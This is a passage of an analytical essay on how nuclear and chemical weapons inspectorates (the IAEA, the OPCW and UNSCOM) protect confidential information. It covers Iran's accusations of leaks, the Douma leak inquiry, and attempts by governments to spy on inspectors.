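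*The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson 2019) used data on intelligence given to the IAEA and found that governments shared more after the agency strengthened its protection of that intelligence, and that the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. Better protection is more likely to explain the increase in sharing than the fall in suspected facilities, because states give up nuclear programmes for many reasons. Even the increase in sharing may have had another cause, since the discovery of Iraq's hidden programme in 1991 gave governments a strong reason to help the agency.

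Secrecy also gives influence to whoever holds the evidence. Carnegie and Carson argue in another article, *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, that states that enforce the rules publicise violations selectively. These states can be just as selective in what they tell the IAEA. Even if the agency examined every tip fairly, it could still investigate mainly the enemies of countries with good intelligence services.

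### The files on Iran

From 2005 the United States, and later other governments, gave the IAEA documents that seemed to describe Iranian work on a nuclear warhead, which the agency called the "alleged studies". Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, cites the writer Gareth Porter's claim that German intelligence had obtained them in 2004 from a member of the Mujahideen-e-Khalq, an Iranian opposition group. Such a source would have had a motive to forge them. Jenkins also points to unexplained errors in the documents and notes that nobody showed Iran the full set, but he acknowledges there is no proof of forgery.

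The agency's leaders treated the files differently. Mohamed ElBaradei, Director General until 2009, at first doubted them. The Washington Institute reported that, towards the end of his term, Iran had been refusing for more than a year to discuss the possible military side of its programme in any substance. His successor, Yukiya Amano, judged the evidence credible and published it in November 2011. In 2015 the agency concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to a nuclear weapon until the end of 2003, and that there were no credible signs of such work after 2009.

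In January 2018 Israeli agents took a large archive of nuclear documents from a warehouse in Tehran, and Israel later shared material with the IAEA. Stolen papers supplied by a country's enemy are weak evidence by themselves, because the enemy could have altered them or left some out. But the agency could test claims about particular places. In 2019 inspectors took samples at a site called Turquzabad, which Israel's prime minister had named in public. In 2020 Iran let them into two more sites after refusing for months. At all three they found particles of processed uranium that Iran had never declared.

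In May 2025 the IAEA concluded that the three sites had been part of an undeclared nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s. On 12 June the Board found Iran in non-compliance with its obligations (The Jerusalem Post, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*). Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States later joined the bombing.

### Should the accused see the evidence?

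Russian diplomats call the IAEA's approach "intelligence-driven". In 2012 Iran's ambassador said Western countries wanted to use this approach to enter "the national security domain" of weaker states. In 2014 Russia's governor on the IAEA Board, Grigory Berdennikov, asked the agency to disclose the origin of any outside information it used and to defend that information's credibility in open discussion.

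Rauf and Kelley proposed that the IAEA borrow from other treaties. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention and the nuclear test ban treaty, an accusing state presents its evidence to a council and the accused state can respond. The council can then stop the inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, while an inspection under the test ban treaty needs the council's approval.

These proposals would give an accused state some protection against forged evidence. But if Carnegie and Carson are right, governments would often withhold their best intelligence to avoid exposing its source. The agency used a better method at Yongbyon and Turquzabad, where it chose a site using outside information and drew its conclusions from its own samples. But a warhead calculation on an old computer leaves nothing to sample, so the accused state has to trust the Director General's judgement.

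### Leaks, alleged transfers and disputed findings

Iran also complains about information leaving the agency. Part of this complaint is true, because journalists regularly see confidential IAEA reports. On 13 November, Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) described one that the agency had circulated to member states that day. Two days later, an Iranian spokesman blamed such leaks on American and European pressure and called them an intentional flaw in the agency's management, according to Sputnik's *US & European Influence Destroys IAEA's Credibility* (2026).

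Since the reports go to member states, a diplomat from any of them could have given one to a reporter. In 2012 officials from a country critical of Iran leaked a graph of nuclear weapon calculations to the Associated Press. Hibbs thought the IAEA had probably already seen the graph, but the leak came from a government. An earlier Iranian complaint, reproduced by Iran Watch, suggests a source closer to the agency, because it concerned information that news agencies and campaign groups had attributed to "senior officials close to the IAEA".

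The charge that the agency secretly gives data to Iran's enemies is much more serious. Between 2010 and 2012, assassins killed four Iranian scientists. Iranian officials suggested that the killers had used information from IAEA interviews and from the Security Council's sanctions lists. The lists were public, so a killer could have learned some names without a leak. One list named Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the nuclear scientist whom Israel assassinated in 2020. In June 2025, Iranian state media said that documents obtained from Israel proved that the IAEA had supplied scientists' names. No outside body is known to have authenticated the documents.

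Iran's parliament voted to suspend cooperation with the agency on 25 June 2025, a day after the ceasefire. Under the law, inspectors may enter only if Iran's Supreme National Security Council is satisfied that the country's nuclear sites are secure. Iranian officials had accused the agency of helping the attackers and of failing to condemn them.

In November 2026, Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, accused Director General Rafael Grossi personally. He told the Russian broadcaster RT that Grossi had become a follower of Iran's enemies and was "relaying information on to them". Prensa Latina's *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026) reported that the IAEA did not immediately respond. Anadolu's longer account of the interview, *İran*, mentions no specific document, date or recipient.

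In 2025 Grossi answered a related charge, that his May report had opened the way for the Israeli attack. He said that the report contained little new and that his agency had no proof of a systematic Iranian effort to build a bomb. This was a fair defence of the report, but it did not address whether anyone at the agency had passed on secrets.

Iran's enemies had other sources. During the June 2025 war, Israeli operatives inside Iran helped target air defences, missile launchers and senior commanders, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran's supreme leader Khamenei orders intelligence overhaul*. The United States has recently offered up to $20 million for information about the nuclear programme. Iran raised the offer in a letter to the IAEA and asked the agency to protect confidentiality. The reward might tempt an inspector or an Iranian engineer, but it also suggests that the United States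 has no source who tells it everything.

Other Iranian complaints concern what the agency publishes. In June 2026 a deputy foreign minister called a report on the lack of access a "tool of political pressure", according to AFP's *Iran denounces 'political pressure' from UN nuclear watchdog*. He argued that nobody could bomb the sites and then blame Iran for inspectors being unable to enter them. Iran's ambassador said in November that blaming Iran reversed cause and effect, according to PressTV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). Iran may have a point about blame, but a biased report would not be evidence of spying.

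Iran's best argument against inspections would hold even if no inspector spied. Inspectors last saw Iran's roughly 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium on 10 June 2025. If they found it again, the IAEA would report this to its members, which include the United States and Israel. The agency's confidentiality rules might keep the exact location out of the report, but even confirmation that the uranium had survived could encourage another attack. *Iran's Nuclear Standoff* (Rahman, 2026) reports that Iran regards calls for wartime inspections as an attempt to gather intelligence for further strikes. Iran would also have reason to say this if it wanted to hide the uranium.

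### The evidence compared with Iraq's

The case against UNSCOM was far stronger than the case Iran has made against the IAEA.

| | UNSCOM in Iraq | IAEA in Iran |
|---|---|---|
| Testimony from inside | Ritter and, in part, Ekéus | None known about secret transfers |
| Documents | Ekéus's memo of 1996; papers cited by The Washington Post | Papers that Iranian state media say came from Israel |
| Response of the governments said to have benefited | US officials confirmed the radio interception | No known admission by the United States or Israel |
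| What the charge specifies | Equipment, places and dates | Scientists' names and unspecified "information" |

Iraq's charge that UNSCOM spied also lacked public proof for more than seven years, until American officials talked to reporters in 1999, so the lack of public proof against the IAEA does not clear it. But Iraq's complaint that American analysts saw the U-2 photographs was specific and correct from the start, and Iran has identified nothing comparable.

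### Inspections at the end of 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. In June, after the United States and Iran signed a memorandum on ending the war, Grossi said that inspections would go ahead, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). Iran's foreign ministry had said the day before that it had no plan to let inspectors into the damaged sites, ANI's *Iran Rejects Nuclear Inspections After US-Israeli Strikes* (2026) reported. By September Grossi was saying there was "no contact" with Iran and "no information", according to Haberler's Turkish news report *UAEA Başkanı Grossi* (2026).

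On 9 September the Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia and China voted against this and can veto any Council action, which the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) therefore described as unlikely. Later that month, Iran's president said his country would accept verification as part of a wider diplomatic agreement.

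Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reported on 19 November that the IAEA's only inspections in Iran in the last quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power reactor. The United States and three European governments said no technical reason prevented inspectors from entering the bombed sites. Iran told the agency that it would not discuss their return while President Trump was threatening further attacks. In early December, Iran's nuclear chief said there were no IAEA inspectors in the country, according to PressTV's *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks* (2026).

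## How the IAEA and the OPCW protect what inspectors learn

Any inspected state may reasonably ask what would stop the IAEA from giving that state's secrets to hostile governments, though Iran has not proved that the agency does this. The IAEA relies on brief promises in its treaties and on internal rules. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has inspected under the Chemical Weapons Convention since 1997, has much more detailed rules, most of them public. Both organisations have more power over their own staff than over the governments that receive their reports.

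### The IAEA's promises

The IAEA's Statute, the treaty that created it, forbids the Director General and staff to disclose industrial secrets or other confidential information they learn through their work. The IAEA's early safeguards rules let employees share such secrets only with the Director General and colleagues he had authorised.

Most countries now have a safeguards agreement based on INFCIRC/153, a model from the early 1970s. Paragraph 5 of the model repeats the duty to protect secrets. It allows the agency to share specific information about a country only with the Board of Governors and with employees who need it for safeguards work, and only as much as that work requires. The agency can publish summary figures on nuclear material only if the Board decides to and the countries concerned agree.

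An inspector's measurement of the uranium in a plant goes to the IAEA's analysts in Vienna. If it reveals a problem, it may also go to the agency's Board of Governors. A state that distrusts some of the Board's members cannot keep them from learning about the problem, because reporting it is part of the agency's job.

Information is safer if the agency never takes it away. Under the model agreement, a state can ask inspectors to study especially sensitive design information on its own premises, and the drawings can stay there provided inspectors can come back to them. In the United States, a company that wants this arrangement asks the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civil nuclear plants. The company must identify the document and explain its reasons in full. The NRC then weighs the company's competitive position against the American promise to cooperate with the IAEA.

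The Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that gives inspectors access to more places, requires the IAEA to keep a stringent system for protecting secrets. The system must cover the handling of information, the terms of staff employment, and what happens after a breach. The Board must approve the system and review it periodically. The protocol leaves classification levels and penalties to the agency's internal rules.

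The IAEA sends its wipe samples to laboratories in several countries under code numbers, so the scientists who find a uranium particle are not told where it came from.

### Why chemical companies wanted detailed rules

OPCW inspectors visit both military sites and private factories, including plants that make pesticides and other ordinary products. Chemical companies often keep a production method secret instead of patenting it, because a patent publishes the method. An inspector's notes on temperatures, catalysts and flow rates could save a competitor years of research.

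Chemical companies had some influence over the Chemical Weapons Convention because governments needed their help to make the inspections work. Their representatives backed a ban at a conference in Canberra in 1989, but throughout the negotiations they pressed for protection of trade secrets.

The convention has an *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, and the OPCW's 2017 policy on confidentiality fills in the details. The policy's examples of the most sensitive information include process flow diagrams, production settings, and lists of customers with the quantities each one bought.

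### A diagram's path through the OPCW

OPCW inspectors checking whether a pesticide plant is making a banned chemical may request a process flow diagram only if their mandate requires it. A state must also receive at least 30 days' notice before anyone at the OPCW is cleared to see confidential information about its territory.

The state decides how sensitive the diagram is. The OPCW has three levels of classification, based on the harm that disclosure would do.

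| Level | Harm from disclosure | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Would prejudice the convention, a state or a company | General reports on inspections, routine confidential letters |
| Protected | May cause substantial damage | Inspection reports and plans, less sensitive commercial data |
| Highly Protected | Would cause serious damage | Samples, site photographs, process flow diagrams |

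If the state assigns no classification level, inspectors have to treat the diagram as Highly Protected. The OPCW cannot lower the classification of a state's information without that state's written consent.

In most inspections the diagram can stay locked up at the plant. If inspectors need to take a copy, the state must know exactly what they have. Information that the state considers confidential may leave the site only if the state consents or has received a copy.

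Staff at headquarters in The Hague file the diagram under a code that hides the plant's name as far as possible. The system records who opens the file and when. An employee normally needs a senior colleague's permission to copy it, and each copy is numbered. Whatever their rank, employees may read the file only if they need it for a task and have written authorisation. The Director-General makes the final decision on who needs what information. When the OPCW no longer needs the diagram, staff destroy it in front of witnesses and keep a written record.

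Other governments do not routinely receive the diagram. They do receive states' declarations and general reports on inspection results, even when these are highly classified, because they are entitled to know whether other states are complying. They must protect this information and, on request, tell the OPCW how they handle it and who has seen it.

Samples are harder to control than diagrams because they can contain more information than the inspectors need. A test for nerve agent might also reveal an unusual ingredient in a commercial product. Outside laboratories therefore sign secrecy agreements, and after testing they destroy the samples or return them to the OPCW. The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention on the condition that no samples taken on its territory go to laboratories abroad.

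Even dust on an inspector's clothes counts as information under the policy. Inspectors may have to change their clothes, clean their instruments or leave personal belongings outside a sensitive area. If a detachable part of an instrument has picked up confidential information, that part can stay at the site. The whole instrument can stay as a last resort.

Inspectors must not seek or record confidential information that has nothing to do with the convention. If they collect some by accident, they must return it or destroy it under the inspected state's supervision. This rule would have barred UNSCOM from using its radio scanners, because they also picked up messages about the Iraqi president's protection.

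### Managed access

Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a challenge inspection, which sends inspectors at short notice to a place where that member suspects a violation. The place might be a missile factory or an intelligence headquarters, so the convention lets the inspected state manage the inspectors' access.

The host can remove secret papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can ask inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of visiting all of them, or let only one inspector into a room. It can also limit the analysis of a sample to checking for chemicals relevant to the convention. The OPCW's software can compare a sample with a library of such chemicals and display only the matches, so inspectors learn nothing about the other ingredients.

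A host that restricts access must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that it is hiding nothing illegal. It might lift part of a cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. American and Soviet escorts did much the same under the INF Treaty.

The state that demanded the inspection may send an observer if the host agrees. The observer could be an intelligence officer, and unlike an inspector, he openly represents his government. OPCW policy makes his government responsible for protecting what he learns. But it doesn't require him to keep what he learns from his government, so the host has to rely on managed access to limit what he sees.

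No state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. Officials have practised managed access in exercises, but they have not had to use it to settle a real dispute between a host with secrets and a government that suspects the host of cheating.

The IAEA's Additional Protocol has its own managed access rules, which protect commercial secrets and information that could help someone make nuclear weapons. For example, an inspector who closely studied the machines in a centrifuge plant could take home knowledge useful to a weapons programme. A state can tell the IAEA in advance where it may want to limit access, but the limits must not stop inspectors from obtaining credible assurance that no undeclared nuclear work is going on at the site.

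In terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, managed access is meant to raise the chance of detection without helping an attacker. It works best when inspectors need only a yes-or-no answer. They can find out whether a tank contains nerve agent without learning what else the factory makes, but they could not have looked for hidden documents in the Special Security Organization's offices without opening its files.

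### Penalties, immunity and compensation

An OPCW employee who discloses information without permission commits a breach, whatever the motive and whether or not the disclosure does harm. An employee can also violate the rules by handling information so carelessly that there is a clear risk of disclosure, even if no disclosure occurs.

When a state alleges a breach of confidentiality, the OPCW's Director-General has to investigate. He can suspend employees or cut off their access to information during the inquiry, and discipline them afterwards. The sanctions for former employees are a written censure, a ban on working for the OPCW again, and the loss of financial entitlements such as those from its savings fund. The IAEA can also discipline or dismiss employees, but its Statute and model safeguards agreement list no penalties for people who have left.

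Neither body can imprison anyone. Employees of both have immunity for what they do in their jobs, so a national court cannot try them for it unless the organisation waives the immunity. This protects inspectors from a host government that might arrest them for an unwelcome finding, but it also protects dishonest inspectors from prosecution.

The OPCW's Director-General may consider waiving an inspector's immunity only if a serious breach has caused damage and he has established who was responsible. Even then, the inspector can be prosecuted only if some country has a law that covers the leak and is willing to enforce it. If an inspector leaked on his own government's orders, his country's courts are unlikely to punish him.

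An inspected state that is dissatisfied with the Director-General's report can take the case to the Confidentiality Commission, which has 20 members, four from each of the convention's five regions. They serve in a personal capacity and cannot hold any other office in the OPCW. The commission first tries to mediate. If that fails, it can make non-binding recommendations. It can impose a binding decision only when two states in a dispute have agreed to accept one.

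Companies cannot take a case to the commission themselves. Under the OPCW's annex, the organisation is also not liable for breaches by its staff. A company therefore depends on its own government, and the policy lets each country decide whether to offer compensation. A 1998 US law lets companies seek damages from the American government for harm done by OPCW inspectors.

The IAEA's model agreement has no such exclusion. A state can bring a claim under international law for damage caused by safeguards, and can take many disputes with the agency to arbitration. To win a claim over a leaked secret, it would have to show that the secret came from the IAEA and not from a spy or an engineer who talked.

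| | IAEA | OPCW |
|---|---|---|
| Serving employee | Discipline, up to dismissal | Discipline; possible suspension during the inquiry |
| Former employee | No penalty listed in the Statute or model agreement | Censure, employment ban, loss of financial entitlements |
| Prosecution for official acts | Only if the agency waives immunity | Only if the Director-General waives immunity after a serious breach |
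| Inspected state | Claim under international law; arbitration of many disputes | Compulsory inquiry; Confidentiality Commission |
| Company | Through its own government | Through its own government or national courts |

### The Douma leaks

The best-documented breach at either body concerns Douma, a Syrian town where dozens of people died in an alleged chemical attack on 7 April 2018. The OPCW's investigators reported in March 2019 that there were reasonable grounds to believe someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon. In 2023 another OPCW team blamed a Syrian air force helicopter.

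Two inspectors disputed how the OPCW reached its conclusion. Ian Henderson, who had helped the investigators in Syria, wrote an engineering assessment arguing that two gas cylinders had more probably been placed by hand than dropped from the air. The assessment appeared on a campaign group's website in May 2019. Brendan Whelan, the main author of an early draft report, objected that the final version left out the opinion of toxicologists the team had consulted in Germany.

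The Deputy Director-General led an inquiry with two outside investigators, as she told member states in *Opening Remarks by the OPCW Deputy Director-General* (Melono 2020). They interviewed 29 people. According to the OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020), Henderson ignored an instruction not to contact outsiders and asked university professors to study the cylinders. He gave them a USB drive that he said contained only public material, but investigators found Highly Protected documents and images on it. He also showed his assessment to at least seven colleagues who had no need to see it.

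The report accused Whelan of discussing Highly Protected information with OPCW staff after he left in August 2018. It also noted that most of the analysis was done after he left and that he had agreed in writing to the interim report. It called both men's breaches deliberate and serious, but the investigators could not establish who had given Henderson's assessment to the website. The OPCW's access records could show who had opened an official file, but were little help in tracing a personal document that Henderson had drafted with outsiders by private email.

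Whelan challenged his punishment at the International Labour Organization's tribunal, which hears employment disputes at many international bodies. In late 2025, the tribunal found that the OPCW had not followed due process and awarded him €20,000 of the €350,000 he sought. Al-Bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal’s ruling proves them right* (2026), a blog post critical of Whelan, points out that the case was about disciplinary procedure and did not decide what happened in Douma.

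Accounts of the rest of the ruling differ. Whelan (2026) wrote that the tribunal had ordered the OPCW to reverse its sanction, which he said included a lifetime ban on working there. According to Al-Bab, the tribunal appeared to have called for the OPCW to withdraw the investigation report, which was still on its website. Either way, the OPCW had failed to make a case against a former employee that held up on review.

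The rules contributed to this by giving one official too many roles. The Director-General protects the secrets, oversees the inquiry and chooses the punishment. He can punish former employees without consulting the disciplinary committee. In this case the two inspectors were also criticising a report issued under his authority. *‘Highly Protected’* (Maté, 2026), an article strongly sympathetic to Whelan, reports that the OPCW counted two of Whelan's letters to the Director-General among his breaches because they gave details of what the toxicologists had said. If that is right, a former inspector could break the rules by warning the head of the organisation about evidence it already held.

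The OPCW had good reason to act against Henderson, whose USB drive was a clear breach. Afterwards it announced more training, yearly declarations by staff that they understood their duties, and a review comparing its rules with those of six other international organisations. The report does not mention waiving anyone's immunity.

The leaks were unusual because they mainly harmed the OPCW, rather than the inspected state, which confidentiality rules exist chiefly to protect. Henderson's assessment supported the Syrian government's case. The Syrian Mission to the OPCW submitted questions about the inquiry in its *Note Verbal* (April 2020) and asked the organisation to publish them.

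### Leaks by governments

A member government can also reveal confidential information. In April 2018 the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, quoted from a Swiss laboratory's confidential report on the poisoning in England of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter. Lavrov said the laboratory had found BZ, an incapacitating chemical, and suggested that this, rather than the nerve agent Novichok, had poisoned them. The OPCW then had to explain that the BZ came from a control sample it had included to test the laboratory. According to Al-Bab's *Denying the Obvious*, Russia had obtained the report secretly.

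Under OPCW rules, a government that appears responsible for a breach of confidentiality must help the Director-General resolve it and take legal action at home. The Director-General can also raise the matter with the Executive Council, but the rules set no fine or other automatic penalty for a government. A government is unlikely to prosecute its own foreign minister for reading a secret report aloud at a news conference.

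Confidential IAEA reports reach bloggers as well as journalists. The IAEA marked *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (2020) for official use only and restricted its distribution, but a law blog posted a copy. A member government could have been the source here too.

### What outsiders cannot check

The IAEA publishes its yearly conclusions about states but keeps most of the evidence confidential. Even in the summary of its restricted report for 2019, the agency wrote only that it could no longer conclude that all nuclear material in one unnamed country was in peaceful use.

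Secrecy at the OPCW protects witnesses from reprisals and experts from pressure, but it also prevents outsiders from judging whether the experts were right. Al-Bab, which defends the Douma findings, acknowledges that this secrecy left the organisation vulnerable and made it easier for critics to invent explanations.

The dispute over the toxicologists shows how secrecy can make a disagreement worse. By Maté's account, the Germans thought the victims' rapid collapse and foaming did not fit chlorine, while a toxicologist consulted for the 2023 report found the symptoms broadly consistent with very high concentrations of it. The OPCW identified neither the Germans nor the later toxicologist, so other scientists cannot compare their qualifications or the evidence each had seen. Leaving out the Germans' opinion does not make the final report wrong, and investigators often have to choose between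 experts.

OPCW policy allows staff to prepare less sensitive versions of confidential material for release, with the consent of any state that supplied the material or is referred to in it. The organisation could have summarised the German toxicologists' reasoning without naming them and explained why it reached a different conclusion.

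## Spying on the inspectorates themselves

Confidentiality rules bind an inspectorate's staff and, less firmly, its member governments, but they don't stop an intelligence service from breaking into its computers or tapping its telephones. The OPCW and the IAEA each hold sensitive information about well over a hundred countries, so one theft can reveal factories and laboratories that the thief could never have visited.

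Governments have different reasons to spy on an inspectorate. An inspected state wants to know what the inspectors suspect, who told them and where they will go next. A powerful member state already receives the inspectorate's reports, but it may want to hear what the inspectorate's head says in private, especially if it hopes to replace him. A third country may just want to get someone else's designs from the inspectorate.

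### The car beside the OPCW

In April 2018 the OPCW was checking Britain's finding that Novichok had poisoned Sergei Skripal and his daughter, and it was about to examine the attack at Douma. Russia had a stake in both cases, because Britain blamed it for the poisoning and many governments blamed its ally Syria for the Douma attack.

Four officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, arrived in the Netherlands on 10 April. They carried diplomatic passports with almost identical serial numbers, according to DutchNews.nl (2018). The next day they hired a Citroën C3 and scouted the area around the OPCW while Dutch agents watched them. On Friday 13 April they set up in the Marriott Hotel next door and parked the car with its boot facing the OPCW, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Dutch ‘thwart’ Russia cyber attack on chemical weapons watchdog* (2018).

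The four men had battery-powered equipment in the boot of the car for breaking into Wi-Fi networks and capturing log-in codes. A jacket on the rear shelf hid the antenna. The equipment was already running when Dutch military intelligence stopped them, according to a defence ministry statement in ASDNews' *Netherlands Defence Intelligence and Security Service disrupts Russian cyber operation targeting OPCW* (2018). The men left their equipment behind when the Dutch escorted them out of the country. A Dutch official said they had not breached the OPCW's security.

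The Dutch, British and American governments blamed the GRU in October 2018 and had strong evidence. Dutch agents had found a receipt for a taxi from a GRU base in Moscow to the airport. Data on the abandoned equipment showed that someone had used it in 2016 at a Swiss hotel where anti-doping officials were staying, and in 2017 at a hotel in Kuala Lumpur. A US grand jury indicted all four men, though no court has tried them. Russia's deputy foreign minister called the American charges "groundless accusations", as the Arms Control Association's *Russia Charged With OPCW Hacking Attempt* reported.

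The GRU usually sent such teams abroad after hacking from Russia had failed to capture the passwords it needed, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Russian GRU Officers with International Hacking*. Even after the team was caught, GRU hackers emailed OPCW employees in May while posing as Swiss federal authorities, according to Duncan's *Minister for Europe statement* (2018). The British government described these emails and an earlier remote attack in April as attempted intrusions, so it is unclear whether any of them worked.

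The four men had planned to go on to Spiez in Switzerland, where a laboratory was analysing chemical agents for the OPCW. They never got there on that trip, yet Lavrov quoted from a Swiss laboratory's confidential report on the Skripal case that same month. If Russia obtained the report secretly, it did so some other way.

PoliticsHome reported that British officials thought the GRU might have wanted to discredit the investigation. The GRU had earlier tried to discredit anti-doping organisations by selectively publishing, and sometimes altering, their stolen medical records. The same tactic could work well against the OPCW. If a hacker published a doctored inspection report, the OPCW might have to reveal a state's secrets to prove which passages were false.

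That November, members created a special fund of €777,175 for computer and building security. The decision, OPCW's *Establishment of a Special Fund for Cybersecurity* (2018), also refers to auditors' findings on disaster recovery, so the Russian operation was probably not the only reason. Britain gave about £700,000 more (OPCW, 2020).

The OPCW escaped this attack because Dutch and British intelligence protected it. An inspectorate has no intelligence service to follow suspicious visitors from the airport, so it has to rely on its host country and the host's allies. In this case one of those allies, Britain, was also the accuser in the Skripal investigation.

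### Listening to the people in charge

In December 2004, three American officials told The Washington Post that the Bush administration had dozens of intercepted telephone calls between Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, and Iranian diplomats. Officials were searching the transcripts for material they could use to remove him (Linzer, 2004, *IAEA Leader's Phone Tapped*). ElBaradei had questioned American evidence of an Iraqi nuclear programme, and some officials now thought he was too soft on Iran.

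The officials who had read the transcripts found no wrongdoing by ElBaradei, according to the Post, as quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Wiretapping ElBaradei*. All the calls they described were with Iranian diplomats, whose telephones American intelligence had obvious reasons to tap, so the United States may have overheard him without targeting his line. But however the Americans obtained the transcripts, using them to try to unseat him was an attack on the agency's independence.

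The agency's spokesman responded calmly to the news, saying "We've always assumed that this kind of thing goes on," according to The Week's *U.S. spied on IAEA*. The campaign to replace ElBaradei failed when the Australian foreign minister, Washington's preferred candidate, declined to stand. The Arms Control Association's *ElBaradei Unopposed for Third Term* reported that ElBaradei ran unopposed.

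In February 2004, Hans Blix said he suspected that the United States had bugged his office and his New York home before the invasion of Iraq. According to Mail & Guardian's *Blix* (2004), he had called in a UN team to sweep both places, and he held sensitive conversations in restaurants or on the street. Dawn's *Blix says he suspects US spied on him* (2004) reported that his suspicions began with a faulty telephone connection and that he admitted he had no hard evidence.

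Blix did have one good reason to suspect a leak. John Wolf, a senior American official, had shown him photographs that Blix believed could only have come from UNMOVIC's office. Wolf refused to explain how he got them, according to The Independent's *UN steps up anti-spying measures as Blix reveals belief he was bugged*. A hidden microphone would not have produced photographs, so if Blix was right about their origin, someone had probably copied them from UNMOVIC's files or taken them out of the building. Either would have broken the one-way rule without Blix knowing.

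A separate claim about Blix's mobile phone rests on one unnamed intelligence source. An Australian radio reporter said the source had told him that someone recorded Blix's calls each time he entered Iraq, and that the transcripts went to the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand (The Irish Times' *Allegations of Hans Blix telephone 'monitoring' emerge*).

Richard Butler was more certain about his own time as chairman of UNSCOM. He said that of course he was bugged, and that he knew because those responsible would come and show him recordings. The Independent reported that he took to holding confidential talks on walks in Central Park. If he was right, a government that supplied him with intelligence was also listening to him.

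The best-documented American operation at the UN targeted diplomats. In March 2003 The Observer revealed an NSA memo ordering more eavesdropping on UN delegations before an expected Security Council vote on Iraq, according to Democracy Now!'s *U.S. Found Spying on Head Of UN Atomic Watchdog* (2004). Katharine Gun, a translator at Britain's signals intelligence agency, had leaked it. British prosecutors charged her under the Official Secrets Act in November 2003 and dropped the case three months later, but the charge strongly suggests that the memo was genuine.

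UNMOVIC reported to the delegations that the memo named as targets, so the NSA could learn by eavesdropping how each of them meant to respond to Blix's findings. The memo does not show that the NSA spied on the inspectors themselves. Clare Short, a former British minister, then said that British spies had also eavesdropped on Kofi Annan. Martin Bright, one of the reporters who broke the memo story, told Democracy Now! that he and his colleagues had already known that Annan's office was bugged.

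### Servers, telephones and stolen questions

On 25 November 2012 a hacker group calling itself Parastoo, Persian for "swallow", published the contact details of more than 100 experts who had worked with the IAEA. It wanted them to sign a petition for an investigation of Israel's nuclear programme. According to RFE/RL, it also threatened to publish more personal information if the killing of Iranians connected with their country's nuclear programme continued. Anyone could have chosen a Persian name, so it is weak evidence of who the hackers were.

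DW's *Hackers steal atomic contacts* (2012) reported that the data came from an old server that the agency had already shut down. The break-in had happened several months before the hackers announced it. Yukiya Amano, then head of the IAEA, said "we don't know everything" but was confident that the hackers had not stolen inspection data (The Jerusalem Post's *Hackers didnt steal sensitive nuclear information*). The stolen list of names was still a serious loss, because assassins were killing nuclear scientists at the time.

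Diplomats said IAEA inspectors suspected that Iranian officials had tampered with their telephones and laptops in early 2011, according to Inquirer Technology's *Diplomats* (2011). Inspectors had to leave their telephones behind when they entered Iran's enrichment plants, so they sealed them in paper envelopes and wrote across the seals. One diplomat said the Iranians had found a way around this but gave no details, and the agency would not comment.

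A rule that protected Iran's secrets had given Iranian officials a chance to access the inspectors' telephones. Olli Heinonen, who had recently left as head of the IAEA's safeguards department, said the telephones held little sensitive material and the laptops were encrypted. He was more worried that someone had planted spyware, which could enter the agency's network when the inspectors returned to Vienna.

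Stolen documents give the clearest picture of what an inspected state can gain by spying on inspectors. *Iran Used Secret U.N. Records To Evade Nuclear Probes* (Norman and Rasmussen, 2022) reports that the nuclear archive Israeli agents took from Tehran in 2018 included confidential IAEA reports that Iran had obtained between 2004 and 2006. Iranian officials had annotated them in Persian and credited "intelligence methods" for getting them. The officials also discussed falsifying company records and cleaning up sites before inspectors arrived.

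One example concerned a company that had supposedly been working on a uranium mine. The Jerusalem Post reported that a senior official pressed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who ran the weapons programme, for a "scenario" to explain to the IAEA why the company's registration records had changed. Someone who knows which records the inspectors have seen can make up a story that fits all of them.

Israel supplied these papers and had a motive to make Iran look bad. But in May 2025 the IAEA made a similar accusation on its own authority, telling member states that it had "conclusive evidence" that Iran had collected and analysed highly confidential agency documents. Rafael Grossi said this dated back "a few years", according to NDTV's *Iran Obtaining Confidential Docs Shows Poor Cooperation*. Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025) write in *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report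 May 2025* that the documents included questions inspectors were planning to ask, and that the agency did not explain how Iran had obtained them.

Iran called the accusation slander, said the agency had offered no proof, and demanded that it withdraw the charge (IAEA's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025)). The agency's finding deserves more weight than Iran's denial, because the agency could recognise its own documents. But outsiders can't tell whether a hacker, a member government or an employee supplied them, and each possibility would call for a different remedy.

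In June 2025 Iran said it had seized thousands of pages about Israel's nuclear programme. Grossi said they seemed to refer to Soreq, a research site that the IAEA inspects, according to The New Arab's *Information obtained by Iran 'seem to refer' to Israeli nuclear research site*. Nothing suggests that the papers came from the agency. But when a country's enemy obtains information about an inspected site, the inspectorate is an obvious suspect.

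### Iraq's watch on UNSCOM

Iraq could watch UNSCOM more closely than any foreign hacker, because the inspectors worked on its territory. Its officials followed the teams and eavesdropped on them, and Blix later took Iraqi bugging for granted.

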